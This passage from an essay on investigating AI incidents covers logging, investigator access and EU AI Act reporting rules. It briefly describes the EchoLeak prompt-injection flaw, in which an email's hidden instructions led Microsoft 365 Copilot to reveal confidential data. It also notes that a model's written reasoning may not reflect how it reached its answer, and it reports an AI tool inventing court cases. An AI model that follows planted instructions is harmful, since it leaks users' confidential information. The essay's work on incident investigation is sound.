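Replay is more useful for testing causes. An investigator who has the original model could run the call 200 times with the transcription error and 200 times without it. If the aid ranked the call too low in 120 runs with the error and only eight without it, the error was very probably a cause. Investigators can almost never run this kind of test on a person. But to establish what the dispatcher actually saw, they need a record made at the time:

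*For any moment in the past two years, the service must be able to redraw from stored records what a dispatcher's screen showed, without running the model again.*

Testers could film the screens during several shifts and compare the film with the redrawn screens at 300 random moments. If all 300 match, they can be 95% confident that the redrawn screens differ from the film at fewer than about one in 100 moments.

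### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues wrote their framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, such as making purchases online. Like HFACS, the four-level classification of human causes, it traces an incident from the final error back to the conditions behind it.

*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, including its training data, the feedback and methods developers used to train it, its system prompt, and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to one use, such as a vague request, an unavailable database, or a web page containing hidden instructions. *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use this term to describe behaviour and do not claim that agents think as people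 do.

They then ask what information would show which factors were present. They distinguish what a developer or the organisation using the system should include in every incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Class of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times |
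| System documentation and access | The exact version, and settings such as temperature and seed | Training details, a log of changes, and secure access to the system |
| Tool information | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | Each request, response and error, and the tool's state before and after |

Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public accounts do not show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the logs, including the model's written reasoning, but Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer.

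Most of this also applies to aids that only advise. The ambulance aid, for example, has training data, scaffolding and outside sources, and it can overlook or misunderstand something. But the framework analyses the agent's errors and not the user's, and its logs would not record that 12 other calls were waiting or that the dispatcher had never seen the aid make this mistake. For an advisory aid, investigators also need records of the display, the workload and the user's training. The paper proposing the framework does not test whether investigators who use it find causes more accurately.

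### Counting incidents from news reports

Without such logs, researchers must rely on what journalists found out. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) starts with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. The team used a language model to pick out the 286 that happened at work, and linked 214 of these to particular tasks, such as researching case law.

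They also surveyed 202 workers about the traits they wanted in an AI system for tasks they knew well, using 12 pairs of opposites such as "imaginative" and "practical". The language model then read the news reports on each incident and classified whether the AI had shown the opposite of a trait that workers wanted, and whether the incident would still have happened without this mismatch. By this method, mismatches caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%. In the most common mismatch, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". In legal work, the problem was often an "imaginative" AI, like the tool that invented court cases for a South African legal team.

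The 84% figure is weak evidence about causes. Almost any AI that makes a factual mistake has been less precise than its users wanted, so identifying the most common mismatch adds little beyond the fact that something went wrong. Two researchers checked the language model's answers on 100 incidents and mostly agreed with them, but they saw those answers before making their own judgments, the arrangement most likely to produce automation bias. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues accept that their method cannot definitively establish causation.

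The paper's second finding, that developers may be responsible for 74% of the mismatched tasks, is even weaker. (The paper's counts, 293 of 378, give 78%.) This finding comes from a survey of 197 developers about the traits they would prefer. They had not necessarily worked on the systems involved, and their preferences do not show what other engineers decided. The study gives designers a reason to ask workers what they need, but only the companies' internal records could show whether small design errors caused these incidents.

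News reports can also make different accidents look alike. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same kind of automated vehicle. Unexpected braking led to one crash, and a misidentified stop sign led to the other. A database could easily list both as collisions with similar injuries.

### Who investigates, and with what access?

The ambulance service could investigate the death itself. It knows how dispatchers work and has their rotas, but it may be unable to examine the model. It also has an interest in blaming the supplier or the dispatcher. The developer can examine the model but knows less about the control room. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have little incentive to publish some of what they find.

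An independent board has less reason to protect either side. The NTSB's mandate, as described in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, covers transport, so a badly ranked emergency call is outside it. But the agency has a practical way to get expertise. It invites manufacturers and airlines to supply engineers, who work under its direction, and it excludes their lawyers.

For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators examine a model on the developer's premises or through a special connection with technical support. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, so such arrangements are possible. But OpenAI collaborated on those tests, and a company may be less willing to cooperate after a death.

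### Secrecy, lawsuits and privacy

Developers have good reasons to protect some information, because competitors could copy their training methods and attackers could exploit a detailed description of their defences. But investigators can read secret material without publishing it. The Indonesian report on Lion Air 610, for example, explained in detail how MCAS worked without printing its code. In many cases the inputs, outputs and version history would be enough, and investigators would need the model itself only if these left the cause unclear.

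Liability is harder to deal with, because a company's frank internal analysis could become the best evidence against it. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* reports that sceptics of mandatory reporting fear higher compliance costs and more lawsuits, while supporters think it could make companies easier to defend in court. Victims' families have a strong claim to the same records, since they may have no other way to prove what happened. American aviation law offers a reasonable compromise, since it bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits but not the use of the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI aids would protect the investigators' analysis but not the logs.

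Dispatchers may object that a record of every click would let managers punish anyone who works slowly. Pilots' unions have long resisted cockpit cameras for similar reasons, although the NTSB has recommended them since 2000. Such monitoring could also make the records misleading to investigators, because staff who know that managers count their clicks may open extra windows to look diligent. Filming the screen and not the person would help, as would a rule that nobody may open the recording of an individual's work except after an accident. Callers also have a right to privacy, which is a reason to delete most records after a fixed period.

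Armed forces can argue that publishing how an aid selects targets would teach an enemy how to hide. This is a good reason to withhold some details, but they can also use it to conceal embarrassing mistakes. Outsiders can do little about this, as the Pentagon's unpublished report on Minab shows. A military could disclose that a database entry was ten years out of date without revealing how it finds missile launchers. An inspector with a security clearance and no ties to the command could decide what to withhold.

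### The law in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include aids that rank emergency calls and many aids sold as medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these requirements, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late.

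| Duty | Aids listed by use, such as ranking emergency calls | Aids in regulated products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, keeping the logs and human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The EU AI Act's logging rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems must record. An ambulance service could probably comply, then, with a log that left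 out what the screen showed. Both the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is too short for some complaints.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, which the article calls automation bias. But awareness is hard to test, and nothing in the experiments on automation bias suggests that awareness alone would prevent it. A standard that required trials with planted errors would be more useful.

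Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days for a death. The provider must also investigate. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If the organisation using the aid cannot reach the provider within 24 hours, it must take over the provider's duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked 30*.

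Under the European Commission's draft guidance, an indirect link between an AI system and harm is enough to make an incident reportable, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. One example is an AI system that gives a wrong medical analysis. The maker of an advisory aid therefore could not avoid reporting by arguing that the human's decision caused the harm. For AI medical devices, however, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only violations of fundamental rights, and deaths come under the separate rules for devices.

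The law leaves other gaps. The reporting duty already applies, but the rules that define high-risk systems take effect later, so it is unclear whether anyone has to report yet. An aid already on the market when those rules take effect is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Aids in aircraft, cars and trains mostly come under separate legislation, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

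The 2026 amendments also narrowed what counts as a safety component of a product. An AI component intended solely for "user assistance" does not qualify, and the provider determines the intended purpose. After an accident, the provider could therefore argue that its aid was never meant to prevent harm, even if users relied on it to do so. Palantir has made a similar argument about checking target data.

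The amendments strengthened access to evidence. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies to explain their systems, give access to them and retain data. These powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. But the Office's task is to find breaches of the law, and it can fine the companies it investigates. It therefore has more power to obtain records than most accident investigators, but engineers also have a reason to tell it as little as possible.

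### Proposals for a standing board

No country appears to have a standing board that investigates AI accidents in every field. OODA Loop's *Is It Time for an AI NTSB?* (2023) observed that such a board had gained little support in the American debate, and most later proposals concern reporting. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants Congress to create a federal system for reporting AI incidents. The FRONTIER bill in Congress combines incident reporting with independent audits and emergency powers, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. StateScoop reports that a proposed framework in Utah would ask companies in the state's AI testing programme to pledge to publish investigation findings, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does.

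Reporting systems can reveal that the same aid has failed in six hospitals, which no single hospital would notice. Someone with the right expertise must then examine the records to find out why it failed. An AI board could build up that expertise and compare cases from competing developers, but AI aids are used in so many fields that its staff would also have to understand emergency medicine, policing and power grids. Existing boards already know their own fields, and the NTSB investigated Uber's self-driving software without an AI board.

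A small team of AI specialists that existing investigators could call on would probably be cheaper and quicker to set up. The team would still need a legal right to see the logs and the model, and fields with no independent investigator would still need to create one. In the ambulance case, a specialist could establish why the model ranked the call too low, but someone would also have to find out why the dispatcher had only six seconds to spend on it.
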